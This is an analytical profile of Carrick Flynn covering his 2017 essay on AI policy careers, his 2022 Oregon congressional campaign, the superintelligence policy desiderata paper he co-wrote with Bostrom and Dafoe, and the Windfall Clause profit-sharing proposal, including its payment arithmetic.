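# Carrick Flynn on AI policy careers, superintelligence policy, the Windfall Clause and export controls

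## Flynn's career and his advice on working in AI policy

Carrick Flynn (born 1986) is an American lawyer and researcher who worked on the governance of artificial intelligence (AI) in the second half of the 2010s and ran for the US House of Representatives in Oregon in 2022. His main work in the field consists of a 2017 essay on careers in AI policy, which he wrote alone; a paper on policy for superintelligent AI, meaning general AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive abilities; the Windfall Clause, a scheme under which AI firms would promise to share extreme profits; and recommendations on US export controls for chips and the machines that make them. He wrote the superintelligence paper, the Windfall Clause report and one of the chip papers with co-authors, so their claims are not his alone.

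### From office temp to researcher

Flynn grew up poor in Vernonia, a timber town in Oregon, and was homeless for a time after a flood destroyed his family's home, according to the Oregon Public Broadcasting profile *What does a crypto tycoon want with Oregon's new congressional district?* (VanderHart, 2022). He attended the University of Oregon on a scholarship, graduated from Yale Law School in 2011, and then spent several years abroad doing legal and human rights work.

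Flynn entered the AI field through a three-week temporary contract as an office manager at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), an Oxford research centre that studied the long-run prospects of humanity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005, and the university closed it in 2024. In an endnote to his 2017 essay *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy*, Flynn recalled flying over from the United States on four days' notice for the chance to learn the field. About two years later, he had been FHI's main recruiter for over a year and was managing its AI strategy programme. Flynn wrote as a member of effective altruism, a movement close to FHI whose members use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers.

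He later moved to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington that studies how new technologies affect national security and advises policymakers. He wrote his papers on chips there.

### The argument of the 2017 essay

Flynn posted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum on 27 September 2017 for readers who wanted to work on AI but did not know where to start. As a recruiter, he had seen many able applicants and very few positions for them, and in the essay he explains this mismatch.

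Flynn first divided the field into kinds of work, warning that his terms were tentative. AI strategy research is the study of how humanity can best manage the arrival of advanced AI, including its political, economic, military and ethical aspects. AI policy implementation is the practical work of getting policies adopted and carried out in governments, companies and charities, including lobbying, communications and allocating funds. Operations means building and running the organisations that support both. Flynn coined the term "disentanglement research" for work that clarifies questions in a field where nobody has yet properly defined the concepts, questions or methods. Researchers could use this way of working in any field, but Flynn thought AI strategy needed a great deal of it because the field was so young.

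Jade Leung, who commented on a draft, noticed a gap in this scheme. Someone has to study which policy mechanisms could carry out a given strategy, and that research is neither strategy nor implementation as Flynn defined them. Much of what think tanks produce falls into this gap, including Flynn's later work at CSET.

The essay's best example of disentanglement came from Ben Garfinkel, another reader of the draft. He asked which AI development scenarios are plausible and how their policy implications differ. AI might improve piecemeal, as industrial technology did, or it might jump from roughly the level of 2017 to systems more capable than people at nearly everything. More likely, Garfinkel thought, its development would resemble neither. Prominent thinkers disagreed about what to expect and had trouble explaining their views to one another because terms such as "recursive self-improvement"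 were so vague. Until someone builds a good taxonomy of scenarios, a claim that some policy helps in scenarios A and B but not in C has no clear meaning, and a policy analyst cannot test it.

Flynn argued that someone first has to disentangle the large questions, such as how arms races start or whether AI research should be open, into smaller ones that ordinary specialists can answer. Their answers give a strategic direction, which leads to concrete policy proposals, and those proposals give work to the many people who are good at getting things done. In 2017, he believed the process was stuck at the first step. Very few people could disentangle well, the skill did not seem to go along with other talents, and the only good sign that someone had it was that they had done it before. His advice on how to do it was to read around, find a topic, and "do magic," and he counted himself among those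 who had tried and failed.

Flynn argued against proposing policies in the meantime because nobody could yet tell whether most of them would help or harm. He thought it was unclear, for example, whether intellectual property law for machine learning should be tighter or looser, whether there should be a national AI laboratory, and whether developers should be strictly liable for accidents, meaning liable without proof of fault. Ordinary political instincts were no guide either. He had heard thoughtful people make tentative but at least minimally plausible cases that openness and antitrust law might be bad for AI and that invasive surveillance might be good, all of which he found counterintuitive. Given this uncertainty, a mistaken early proposal would be worse than none because policy is path-dependent. It is hard to pass a law that reverses one you recently lobbied for, and it is easier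 to start an arms race than to stop one.

### What he advised people and governments to do

Most people who wanted to help therefore could not yet do so directly, however talented they were, and Flynn stressed that this did not reflect on their worth. He advised them to build skills and get into positions of influence so that they could move quickly once the direction was clear. He wanted them to prepare quickly because, if the questions took long to resolve and AI developed fast, there might be little time left to act, and the work would then require many well-placed people at once.

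The US federal government was his first choice of workplace, and he thought an influential post there worth aiming at even with a low chance of getting it. He also listed technology companies, lobbying, grantmaking, think tanks, and party and electoral politics. A few kinds of expertise were scarce enough to be useful immediately:

- Mandarin, Chinese politics or the Chinese machine learning community
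- international relations, especially cooperation, institutional design and the history of transformative technologies
- high-level experience in policy, diplomacy or defence
- forecasting, of technology and of other things
- quantitative social science
- law and policy

The other immediate need was for operations staff. FHI alone had four such posts to fill within months. Flynn thought this shortage was smaller than the shortage of disentanglers but made it worse, since a research group needs people to run it. One reviewer said the field badly needed new institutions to house strategy research, but could not know which ones to build until that research had got further. Another reviewer disliked the idea of highly qualified people taking junior office jobs in the hope of moving into research, because this could harm an organisation's culture. Flynn thought this was probably right, or at least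 plausible, though he had got in more or less that way himself.

He considered only three recommendations for governments robust: fund safety research, commit to a common good principle (in effect a pledge to develop advanced AI for everyone's benefit), and avoid arms races. He also tentatively suggested that governments could jointly fund research projects in relatively neutral countries. These projects would be open to any member and bound to the common good principle.

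These proposals are thin, as Flynn's own argument implies they must be. "Avoid an arms race", for example, doesn't explain how to avoid one. In a comment that Flynn included in the endnotes, Miles Brundage made much the same point about the fourth proposal. He wrote that we "know" arms races are probably bad, but there are many ways to avoid one and nobody knows which is best. He added that new international projects could leak information and politicise the subject, and that governments might do better to subsidise existing developers that open themselves to inspection. Lee Sharkey, commenting under the post, had looked for writing on joint intergovernmental research and found little. Sharkey thought such projects were among the few tools that could plausibly slow an international race, and so wanted them studied urgently before anyone recommended them.

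### Where readers disagreed

Flynn reported a wide consensus against premature proposals. In a long comment on the essay, one reader disputed that consensus using Flynn's own premise that early policies are hard to reverse. The commenter argued that this would be true whoever made the policies. China had published a national AI strategy a few months before, and Washington think tanks were hiring. If strategists held back, other people would produce "less considered policy" and gain the reputation and access that come from being early. The commenter also doubted that the wait would ever end, because AI strategy is full of what planners call wicked problems, which have no agreed definition and no point at which they are plainly solved. Confidence in any recommendation would therefore stay low however much research came first. Another reader put the time for useful action in some areas at one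 to five years and preferred to start small, watch what happens and correct.

This seems to me the objection that does the most damage.

Path dependence supports waiting only if nobody else is shaping policy in the meantime, and others were. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, counts six factions now contesting AI policy in the United States and $72.3 million that AI-focused super PACs spent on the 2026 midterm elections. The record is more mixed on the commenter's fear that cautious strategists would be sidelined, since $44.4 million of that money came from groups that favour safety or oppose the industry and $27.9 million came from the industry's side. Flynn did not keep to the waiting rule for long, and by 2020 he was recommending specific export controls. He and the commenter were closer on careers than on proposals, since the commenter agreed that people should get into influential positions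 early.

A reader with experience of the medical establishment criticized the method. Leung had suggested that disentanglement could involve breaking a future scenario into hypotheses that do not overlap and together cover every case. The reader wrote that if ten clever effective altruists tried this for medicine, they would produce nonsense that an experienced insider could refute in minutes. AI strategy depends on governments and companies, which are just as complicated, so the reader argued that the way to understand them is to work in them. The objection is weaker against a question like Garfinkel's, which is largely about technology and concepts, than against questions about how a ministry or a company will behave. Even so, it changes the meaning of Flynn's career advice, which treated a government job as a place to wait until the strategists had found a direction. If the reader is right,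 the people in those jobs are learning things the strategists need, and the direction has to come partly from them.

Several readers complained that they could not tell what disentanglement research was. One had searched the websites of FHI and another AI research institute for the word, found nothing, and asked for three examples with a sentence or so on each. Another suggested that if good disentanglement is easy to recognise once someone has done it, as Flynn had written, Bostrom could test people with a short essay on an ill-defined question, and somebody could grade the answers quickly. This reader said Flynn's essay had persuaded him that the problem mattered and that he was probably no use for it. A reply that appears to be Flynn's describes very good analytic philosophy as the nearest existing discipline and offers as models Bostrom, Thomas Schelling on nuclear strategy, Ronald Coase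 in economics and "maybe Feynman". This list of exceptional people helps readers recognise the work but doesn't help them learn to do it. The proposal for a test got no visible answer.

The essay is now labeled "No longer endorsed", with no explanation. Three years after it appeared, a reader asked Flynn for an updated assessment, and the thread shows no reply.

Parts of the advice lasted longer than the endorsement. The forum's reference entry, *Disentanglement research*, credits Flynn with the term, and *Long-term AI policy strategy research and implementation* (2021), a career guide, still lists such research among the field's needs. The guide's advice for the first few years is to learn the issues, learn how government works, meet people and do research "rather than pushing for a specific proposal", because it is easy to make things worse by accident. Flynn urged the same caution, but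 the guide shares more of the medical reader's emphasis on learning from institutions. Flynn told people to use 80,000 Hours' *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*, but 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that grew out of effective altruism, now warns that it is probably outdated and sends readers to newer guides. Flynn's picture of implementers waiting for something to implement is also out of date, because in 2026 rival groups already have detailed positions on questions such as whether one federal law should override state laws.

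### The 2022 campaign

Flynn moved back to Oregon when the pandemic began, and in February 2022 he announced that he was running for the Democratic nomination in the state's new 6th congressional district. He told VanderHart that he was running to work on pandemic prevention. He had helped write a policy that became part of a White House proposal, but the plan was dropped from the infrastructure bill that Congress passed in 2021, and he wanted to fix that. His website gave higher billing to other subjects, including technology jobs, universal health care and bipartisanship. VanderHart's profile mentions AI as Flynn's former field and as a concern of effective altruists, but not as a campaign issue. Campaigning on AI was unusual then, but by November 2026, 56% of voters in an exit poll cited by Gage called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote.

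The race became famous for the money spent on it. Sam Bankman-Fried, then the billionaire head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and a prominent effective altruist, financed Protect Our Future, a super PAC (a group that may spend without limit on an election but may not coordinate with the candidate). By late April it had spent over $7 million on Flynn, more than all the other Democrats in the race combined had raised or given their own campaigns. Its final spending on him was $10.5 million according to The Economist's *America's costliest House race and the ideology that made it so*, and $11 million according to MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism, where the far future counts a lot more* (2022). House Majority PAC, a group close to the Democratic leadership in Congress that seldom took sides in primaries, spent roughly another $1 million. FTX collapsed that November, and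 a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later.

Six rival candidates jointly condemned House Majority PAC's spending, and Senator Jeff Merkley called it "flat-out wrong". Others objected that the party's leaders were passing over women of colour with records in public office, including state representative Andrea Salinas. One rival filed a complaint alleging that Flynn had given the super PAC special access to campaign footage, which his campaign denied. Reporters also found that Flynn had voted in only two of the past 30 elections. His spokesperson replied that Flynn had spent many years abroad and had voted in a local recall a few weeks earlier (Willamette Week, *Carrick Flynn, Crypto-Backed Candidate in New Congressional District, Has Rarely Voted*, 2022).

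Flynn said he had never been in contact with Sam Bankman-Fried, though he had known Bankman-Fried's brother Gabe, who ran a pandemic-prevention group, since at least 2019. He told The Hill, for *Mystery candidate shakes up Oregon House contest*, that the outside money had surprised him as much as anyone. He laughed off a tweet that called him a "Manchurian candidate", a politician under someone else's control, and talked of hanging it on his wall (WGLT, 2022). Willamette Week questioned him hardest, in *Carrick Flynn Says He's No Instrument of Crypto Cash* (2022), repeatedly asking whether such spending was good for democracy. Flynn did not answer yes or no, but said that his message was resonating, that he disliked the campaign finance system, and that he would gladly help reform it.

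Salinas won on 17 May with 26,101 votes, and Flynn came second of nine candidates with 13,052. National super PACs had by then spent more than $13 million trying to elect him, according to Willamette Week's *Crypto-Backed Oregon Congressional Candidate Loses to Andrea Salinas Despite $13 Million* (2022). In *Some potential lessons from Carrick's congressional bid* (2022), Daniel Eth, a sympathetic observer, blamed the loss on Flynn's lack of local connections, recent return to the state and inexperience at talking like a politician.

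Flynn does not appear to have published anything on AI, or made any public statement about it, since the campaign.

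## Policy for superintelligent AI: the paper with Bostrom and Dafoe

While at FHI, Flynn wrote a paper with Nick Bostrom and the political scientist Allan Dafoe on what public policy should aim for if superintelligent AI is coming. They released a first version, *Policy Desiderata in the Development of Machine Superintelligence*, in 2016 and had reached version 4.3 by 2018. Flynn recommended the paper to newcomers in his 2017 careers essay, and Oxford University Press published it in 2020 as a chapter in a collection on the ethics of AI. The paper lists twelve desiderata, which are properties that a good policy or institution should have.

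The abstract of the first version called it plausible that superintelligent AI would arrive "in the coming decades or century". The final version, *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020), assumes without argument that it may arrive this century, though a footnote cites surveys of AI researchers who took the prospect seriously. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn picture cheap machines that can do almost all human work, including research. Early versions might quickly build better ones, and economic growth might become hundreds or thousands of times faster. Bostrom and his co-authors invite readers who find this incredible to treat the paper as an intellectual exercise.

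### The vector field approach

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn ask in which direction superintelligent AI should shift a policy view, whatever view one starts from. They did not want to defend one moral theory, or to assume one and see what followed. They call their method a "vector field" approach, after the mathematical picture of a map with an arrow at every point. Each point is a political position, and the arrow shows which way to move from it.

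Their example is economic equality. Suppose someone thinks that states should now give equality weight X. If superintelligent AI were on its way, special circumstances Y would hold, and that person should then give equality weight f_Y(X). The simplest f adds a fixed amount, so that f_Y(X) = X + c, and a socialist and a libertarian would both change their weights by the same amount. A more complicated f might change what equality means, because some kinds of inequality could stop mattering while others became more important.

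This helps only if f shows a pattern across different moral views. If superintelligent AI had unrelated implications for each ideology, f would be a mere "lookup table", and analysts would have to go back to arguing about which ideology is right or work through them one at a time. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn think that at least some circumstances push many views in the same direction.

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn require each desideratum to be universalizable, meaning that one could recommend it to all actors at once. They deliberately exclude advice that fails this test. For example, the approach of superintelligent AI might give two countries more reason than usual to harm each other, but nobody wants every country in that position to follow the advice to attack more. The requirement is sensible for a list of shared aims, but it leaves out a lot of what drives real governments and companies.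 An actor that expects to win a race to superintelligent AI has a strong reason to race, yet the paper treats races only as something to prevent.

### Efficiency: speed, safety and drastic measures

The first group of desiderata concerns the total good that the world can get from AI. Superintelligent AI could greatly raise the limit on what an economy can produce, so wasting the opportunity would be an unusually large loss. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn therefore call for *expeditious progress*, meaning that safe superintelligent AI should arrive eventually, and preferably soon enough to benefit people now alive. The date could matter a great deal to them if the technology leads to cures for ageing. But the risk of human extinction might also be substantial, so the paper adds *AI safety*, which covers both techniques for making AI behave as intended and conditions that encourage developers to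 use them. It also includes *non-turbulence*, because rapid change could break up existing agreements and leave regulators behind.

*Conditional stabilization* is the most drastic desideratum. Superintelligent AI might make it possible to invent a weapon that could destroy humanity and that anyone could build cheaply. Developers racing to be first might cut back on safety research or skip tests. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn conclude that if only drastic measures would avert a catastrophic failure of global coordination, someone must be able to take them in time. Their examples are intensive global surveillance, strict suppression of dangerous technology or scientific knowledge, and a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making body at the top. They also suggest milder preparations, such as practising on existing global coordination problems.

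The condition makes this proposal sound safer than it is. Nobody can set up worldwide surveillance in the week it becomes necessary, so the capacity has to exist beforehand. Whoever controls that capacity has enormous power even if the catastrophe never comes.

### Allocation: three arguments for sharing the benefits

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn first argue for sharing the gains from AI because everyone shares the risk. A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would still bear her share of the danger from it, so in fairness she should get a share of the gains if things go well. They call this *universal benefit* and generalise it into a Risk Compensation Principle: policymakers should consider compensating people for the risks that others impose on them, especially where the harm would kill them and so could not be compensated afterwards. They warn that a clumsy version of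 this principle would discourage useful experiments. The argument also has a gap, because the girl gets her share only if the gamble succeeds, and nobody has asked her whether she wants to take it.

The next argument relies on self-interest. Nobody knows who will build superintelligent AI, or where, so everyone is behind something like the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", where people choose a society's rules without knowing their own place in it. An extra dollar is usually worth less to the rich than to the poor, so most actors should want insurance that redistributes some of the winner's gains. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn apply the same reasoning to power. Most people would rather be certain of controlling their own life than take a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90% chance of controlling none, although the expected number of lives is one in both cases.

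This argument weakens as the likely winners become easier to identify, because they then have less reason to insure everyone else. That had only partly happened when Bostrom (2026) wrote in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that it was unclear which developer was ahead and that any lead amounted to a few months.

The last argument is that many values need only limited resources, so in a rich enough world a tiny share of output could satisfy them. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn therefore want *epsilon-magnanimity*, a guaranteed small share for values that few people oppose for any reason other than cost. (Mathematicians use the Greek letter epsilon for a very small positive quantity.) It might hardly matter whether an extremely rich state gives 0.1% or 10% of its output to the rest of the world, as long as it gives something.

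They illustrate this with a basic income. Paying $40,000 a year to each of the 7.6 billion people alive in 2018 would cost $304 trillion. For that to be 5% of gross world product (GWP), the world economy's total annual output, GWP would have to be about $6 quadrillion. In 2017 it was $81 trillion at market exchange rates, or $128 trillion adjusted for price differences between countries. The economy would therefore have to grow by a factor of roughly 50 to 75, which takes about six doublings. Output per person doubled about every 35 years over the past century, so at that rate it would take around 210 years. They cite the economist Robin Hanson, who has argued that an economy run by emulated human brains might double every year or even every month, in which case six doublings would take six years or six months.

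The arithmetic is right, but it includes only the cash, while in the main text the 5% is also supposed to pay for "futuristic-quality healthcare" and entertainment. It also holds population at its 2018 level, although the paper elsewhere considers digital minds that multiply very quickly.

The final desideratum in this group is *continuity*. The authors think an AI transition is unusually likely to concentrate or reshuffle wealth and power. Income could shift from workers to owners of capital, the first developer might gain a decisive advantage, and a regime with automated police would no longer need the support of its public or wider elite. People who dislike such shifts, or expect to lose from them, should want institutions to remain reasonably stable.

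In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) applies several of these ideas to a concrete proposal. Private companies would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), and people and governments around the world would be free to buy shares in them. He points out that a nationalised American project would give no ownership to the 95.8% of humanity who live elsewhere. Bostrom calls the model "basically the status quo" and is not strongly convinced of it. It serves continuity well because it relies on existing property law, but it does much less for universal benefit, since the girl in Azerbaijan needs money to buy shares. Bostrom replies that the realistic alternatives would probably give her even less, and that governments or charities could buy shares for people like her. That may be true, but the proposal doesn't give her the compensation she was owed according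 to the earlier paper.

He also returns to epsilon-magnanimity. If one slightly generous person ended up with 1,000 galaxies and gave away 0.1% of them, everyone alive could have ten solar systems each. But he now adds that some preferences are positional, meaning that people want more than others have, and abundance can't satisfy those. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* rejected the idea of letting a winner take the universe and hoping for "some scraps". The 2020 paper partly answers this worry by asking for a guarantee and suggesting that one way to get it is to let many actors with different values shape the future.

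### Population: minds that people can copy

Some future AI systems may be sentient, and Flynn, Bostrom and Dafoe want policy to prevent their mistreatment, which the three call *mind crime*. They give four reasons for special concern. Lawmakers are not used to considering the welfare of software. A digital mind can suffer inside a processor without a face or voice to show it. It may be unclear what counts as mistreatment, because a digital mind could experience the same treatment differently from an animal. And it may become cheap to create such minds in vast numbers. Developers could do this by accident, since training often produces many versions of an AI agent. According to the paper, the problem could arise well before AI reaches human level.

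Digital minds that could be copied would also disrupt ordinary population policy. Today, a state can support children whose parents don't, but it could not support an unlimited number of digital children. Flynn and his coauthors want *population policy* to prevent growth that drives average incomes down to subsistence. One option they mention is requiring anyone who creates a digital mind to first set aside enough money for it to live well.

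Voting is a harder problem, because if digital minds have one vote each, someone can win an election by making copies. A democracy would then have to deny some persons an equal vote, restrict the creation of new persons, or let political power go to whoever can pay for the most copies. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn suggest one form of the first option, in which a voter who creates a new person shares their vote with that person. Someone who made 999 copies would then have a thousandth of a vote, and so would each copy. This removes the incentive to make copies for votes, but it would also apply to biological children, so members of large families would have less say than members of small ones. Bostrom now says it is urgent to work out terms on which humans can live with AIs that have moral status and political rights, which is the subject of a later paper he wrote with Carl Shulman.

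### Process: wise, fast and adaptable government

The last group concerns how governments and other bodies make decisions. Superintelligent AI would make many familiar assumptions obsolete, so decision-makers would need *first-principles thinking, wisdom and technical understanding*. They would also need *adaptability*, because even well-established norms might stop working. The example in the paper is consent. If an AI system could persuade almost anyone of almost anything, agreeing to a deal would no longer show that the deal was acceptable. People might need their own AI adviser before their consent could count.

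*Speed and decisiveness* matter because countries usually take years to negotiate and ratify a treaty, while a transition to superintelligent AI might change the world much faster. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn therefore want governments to be able to change constitutions quickly and impose global arrangements at short notice. The one alternative they allow is to slow AI development until ordinary politics can keep up.

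A government that can rewrite its constitution in a week can abolish its opponents' rights just as quickly. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn value legitimacy and accountability, but they do not explain how to preserve them at this speed. In his 2025 paper, Bostrom accepts that fast decisions would depend heavily on the values and competence of the few people in charge. He suggests placing government representatives inside AI companies or setting up boards to monitor the companies continuously. These measures are more practical than instant global government, though they still give a small group wide discretion.

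### How neutral is the list?

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn claim only to be "somewhat neutral" between common moral views, and several of their desiderata are conditional. Universal benefit applies to people who care about fairness, and continuity to people who dislike upheaval or expect to lose from it. Epsilon-magnanimity is conditional too. In their factory farming example, a planner will ban the practice once society is rich enough, but only if the planner cares at least slightly about animals. In the paper's notation, f_Y(X) can be large for any X above zero and still be zero when X is zero.

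Continuity is the least neutral of the twelve desiderata. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn admit in a footnote that if everyone swapped places at random, the poor would gain on average and the elite would lose. They reply that people who favour redistribution for unselfish reasons usually want less inequality, not for a few poor people to trade places with the rich. A poor person concerned only with their own prospects could still reasonably prefer the swap.

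The desiderata also conflict. Faster progress leaves less time for safety work, and a body strong enough to stabilise the world is itself a dangerous concentration of power. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn want a good proposal to satisfy every desideratum "to a high degree" but give no rule for trading one against another. Their method could not supply one as it stands, because it gives the direction in which policy should shift but not how far, so it can show that speed and safety both matter more than usual without showing which should give way.

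Bostrom examines this trade-off in his 2026 paper on timing. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligent AI and 1,400 years with it, if it goes well. Launching it immediately then raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97%, since 3% of 1,400 years is roughly 40. When he adds the option of waiting while safety improves, the best delay is usually a few years at most, but much longer if the initial risk is very high and safety improves slowly. Under many of the assumptions he tries, the best course is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before full deployment. He cautions that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

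To get numbers, Bostrom had to choose one moral standard, which the 2020 paper avoids doing. He chose the interests of people who already exist, and notes that very long delays can be best if future generations count as well. The same circumstances can therefore favour speed under one moral view and delay under another, and the vector field approach stops being useful in such cases. Even among existing people, Bostrom finds that the old, sick and poor should generally want an earlier launch than people who are comfortable. One critic on LessWrong objected that the calculation assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems. Bostrom replied under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he did not endorse this standard all things considered, but that it could be one "caucus" in a moral parliament, an imagined assembly where rival moral theories bargain. Someone would still have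 to decide how much weight each theory gets in that parliament.

### If the assumption is wrong

The paper's vector field approach is meant to work for people with different values, but it relies on the same factual assumptions throughout and ignores whether its proposals would do harm if those assumptions proved false. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor challenge that kind of reasoning in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that defending against superintelligent AI means concentrating power and controlling the technology centrally, and that this makes other dangers worse, including inequality, surveillance and the erosion of democracy, if AI turns out to be more like earlier technologies. They therefore think policymakers should prefer measures that people with many different values can accept and that do no harm if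 their main assumption proves false.

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a 2026 follow-up from the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan call a government measure extraordinary if it restricts people because of harms that have not happened yet, burdens people who are not responsible for those harms, and bypasses normal democratic procedures. Global surveillance under conditional stabilization could easily do all three. They recommend resilience measures instead, such as better cyber defences for hospitals and stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

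This is a serious objection to conditional stabilization and to fast global decision-making. It does little to weaken the case for universal benefit or for technical understanding in government, which would be worth having in either future. It also doesn't settle what to do about a cheap weapon that could kill everyone, since resilience requires that some people survive the first attack. Bostrom has become more explicit about the opposite danger, warning in his 2026 paper that the apparatus needed to enforce a pause in AI development could push the world towards totalitarianism.

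The paper's purpose is also unclear. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn say more than once that their list is incomplete, but they do not estimate how much is missing or explain why it was worth drawing up at this stage. Much of what they write about allocation and process would apply to any major technological upheaval, including the industrial revolution. They leave concrete proposals to later research and expect them to differ for each actor. The Windfall Clause is one such proposal, for AI companies to share the benefits.

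## The Windfall Clause: how firms would share extreme profits from AI

The Windfall Clause is a contract in which an AI firm promises to give away part of its profits if they ever become enormous. Cullen O'Keefe (lead author), Peter Cihon, Ben Garfinkel, Carrick Flynn, Jade Leung and Allan Dafoe proposed it in *The Windfall Clause* (2020), a report from FHI's Centre for the Governance of AI. OpenAI helped fund the work and employed O'Keefe by the time the report came out. In a talk also called *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe presented the scheme as a way to serve Bostrom's common good principle, which Flynn had in 2017 urged governments to adopt.

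A firm would sign the clause while a windfall was still unlikely. It would owe nothing at ordinary levels of profit, a little as it approached a windfall, and a great deal beyond that. O'Keefe and colleagues use annual pre-tax profits of 1% of gross world product as a rough threshold. The money would go to a distributor, a separate body that signs the contract with the firm and spends what it receives for the common good. The moral case is much the same as in the paper with Bostrom: AI should benefit everyone, and its arrival should cause as little upheaval as possible.

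### Why a firm might sign, and who would spend the money

Nobody can force a firm to sign, so signing has to be in the firm's interest. O'Keefe and colleagues expect a signatory to gain goodwill among customers and to recruit more easily, since many AI researchers care about how their employer behaves. They cite a study in which firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than firms with a poor one. The study compared different firms, so it doesn't show that a pledge would let a firm pay less.

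The other motive is political, since a government may be slower to seize a company or tax it heavily if the company has already promised to share its gains. O'Keefe and colleagues found a precedent in the Belgian Congo, where the mining company Union Minière du Haut-Katanga made huge profits from uranium for the atomic bomb. In 1946, fearing criticism and nationalisation, it offered the colonial government a cheque for social welfare. The governor refused it because he did not want to draw attention to the size of the profits.

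The distributor has to do as much good as it can with each dollar, and it has to be accountable so that nobody can divert the money to a favoured country or cause. It also has to be legitimate, which means giving the people it serves some say, and acceptable to firms. These aims can conflict. Experts trying to do the most good per dollar would probably send most of the money to the poorest countries, and people elsewhere might reject a scheme that gave them nothing. O'Keefe and colleagues sketch three possible distributors without choosing between them: a grant-making fund run by experts from several countries, a trust with every living person as an equal beneficiary, and a fund that pays teams to apply AI to the United Nations' development goals.

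### The Windfall Function

The Windfall Function is the schedule that sets how much a firm owes. O'Keefe and colleagues give an illustrative version that works like income tax, with each rate applying only to the profit inside its bracket. Their example is a firm that earns $5 trillion in 2060, in a world economy of $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars).

| Profit as a share of GWP | Rate | Profit in this bracket | Amount owed |
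|---|---|---|---|
| 0% to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2.412 trillion | $24.12 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2.32 trillion | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | none | $0 |

The firm owes $488.12 billion, a little under 10% of its profit. An extra dollar of profit always leaves it better off, because crossing a threshold changes the rate only on the profit above that threshold. The 1% bracket roughly matches what a typical large American company already gives to charity. It is meant to get the firm and the distributor used to the arrangement while the sums are small, and to make it harder for a firm that has been paying for years to deny that the contract binds it.

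In 2018 only Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, made a profit above 0.1% of GWP. It made about $111 billion after tax, when GWP was $85.8 trillion. Apple came second with $59.5 billion, or just under 0.07% of GWP (O'Keefe and colleagues put it at about 0.06%). But the Function uses profit before tax. On that measure Aramco made about $213 billion and would have owed roughly $1.3 billion, while Apple made about $73 billion, or 0.085% of GWP, and would have owed nothing.

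The technology firms Apple, Microsoft and Alphabet, Google's parent company, have since passed the 0.1% threshold. Apple earned about $133 billion before tax in its 2025 financial year, or 0.11% of a GWP of about $117 trillion, and would have owed around $160 million. All three firms were still far from a windfall, since 1% of GWP was nearly nine times Apple's profit.

### Why directors may make the promise

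Directors have to act in the company's interests, so a shareholder might sue them for promising to give away hundreds of billions of dollars. O'Keefe and colleagues concentrate on Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. Its courts usually defer to directors' business decisions but require charitable gifts to be "reasonable". To judge this, they use the limit on tax-deductible corporate giving, 10% of taxable income, as a guide. A payment under the Clause could easily exceed that.

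O'Keefe and colleagues answer that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day of signing. They compare it with share options. Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg a large block of options in 2005, when investors valued the company at $100 million, and he later made more than $5.3 billion from them before tax. That would have been absurd pay for the head of such a small company, but nobody knew in 2005 what the options would be worth. A shareholder who objected to the Clause would also normally have only three years from signing to sue.

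To estimate the expected cost, O'Keefe and colleagues suppose that a firm in 2019 has a 1% chance of reaching the $5 trillion profit by 2060, and that it would then owe $488.12 billion every year forever. They reduce future payments by 10% for each year of delay, multiplying by 0.9 each time. With payments starting 41 years away, the sum is

488.12 × (0.9⁴¹ + 0.9⁴² + ...) = $64.9 billion,

and 1% of that is $649 million. The largest corporate donor of 2015, the drug company Gilead Sciences, gave $414 million in cash that year, in the same 2010 dollars.

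Dividing by 1.1 for each year, the usual way to apply a 10% discount rate, shrinks distant payments more slowly and gives an expected cost of about $1.08 billion. This correction doesn't weaken the legal argument much, particularly since Gilead's figure covers a single year and the Clause's covers all future payments.

Timing matters far more. If payments began ten years after signing instead of 41, the report's method would put the cost at about $17 billion, assuming a 1% chance of a windfall, or $170 billion at 10%. A board would struggle to justify that as ordinary corporate charity. O'Keefe and colleagues write that "the clock is ticking" because the closer a firm gets to a windfall, the more the promise costs and the weaker the legal case for making it.

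### Evasion and enforcement

A firm that owed hundreds of billions of dollars would try hard to avoid paying. It might book its profits in a subsidiary, so O'Keefe and colleagues propose that the contract cover the parent company and everything it owns. Paying the money to shareholders first would be illegal, because companies may pay dividends only from what remains after their liabilities. Selling the AI system to a firm not bound by the Clause should not help either. The sale price would count as profit, so shareholders would lose unless the buyer paid more than the system was worth.

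The reply about sales works only if the windfall is already certain. Suppose that in the 2060 example a firm has a 10% chance of making $5 trillion, and sells its technology beforehand for the expected value of $500 billion. It then owes 1% of the amount above $268 billion, or $2.3 billion. If it had kept the technology, its expected payment would have been $48.8 billion. By selling early, the firm avoids most of the obligation because the higher rates never apply.

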